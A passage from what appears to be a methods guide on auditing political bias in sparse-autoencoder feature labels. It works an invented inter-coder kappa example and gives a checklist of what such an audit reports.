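Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In this invented example, a left-leaning coder and a right-leaning coder judge 100 labels.

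| | Right-leaning coder: loaded | Right-leaning coder: neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-leaning coder: loaded** | 10 | 5 |
| **Left-leaning coder: neutral** | 10 | 75 |

They agree on 85 labels, so $p_o = 0.85$. The left-leaning coder calls 15 percent loaded and the right-leaning coder 20 percent, which gives

$$p_e = 0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.71, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.48$$

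This is much less impressive than 85 percent, and it is at the bottom of the range for DECODE's experts, who had kappas of 0.48 to 0.66 on a different task.

A low kappa can be informative when the coders disagree politically. If two conservatives agree with each other much more than either agrees with a progressive, the disagreement probably comes from politics rather than unclear instructions. The group should read the 15 labels that only one coder called loaded before it settles anything by majority vote, because the side with more coders could outvote the other. If no neutral wording satisfies both sides, the label can quote the words on which the feature fires.

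### What to report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* includes a short checklist for label scores: the corpus, how the researchers selected the examples, the number of random draws, the explainer and its version, and at least one measure of stability. A political audit needs several more entries.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Concept and use | The written definition, borderline cases and the planned use |
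| Dictionary | Model, layer, size, sparsity, training texts, and whether the SAE was trained on the base or chat model |
| Candidate features | How the group searched, and which features it rejected and why |
| Labels | Explainers and versions, prompts, number of runs, and whether the explainers received promoted tokens |
| Scores | Corpus, selection of examples, types of hard negatives, number of draws, stability, and results with shuffled labels |
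| Framing | Results of the name swap, by explainer |
| Coverage | Precision and recall for each party, with margins of error |
| Probe | Accuracy from the model's activity, all features, the selected features and the labels |
| Intervention | Strengths, random comparisons and effects on non-political prompts |
| Human coding | Sample size, coders' politics, kappa within and between political groups, and unresolved cases |

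The group should also publish the original and corrected labels side by side, with the feature numbers. Other researchers can then check whether a later version of the explainer repeats the same mistakes, and anyone who has used the original labels can see which of their results depended on labels that changed.
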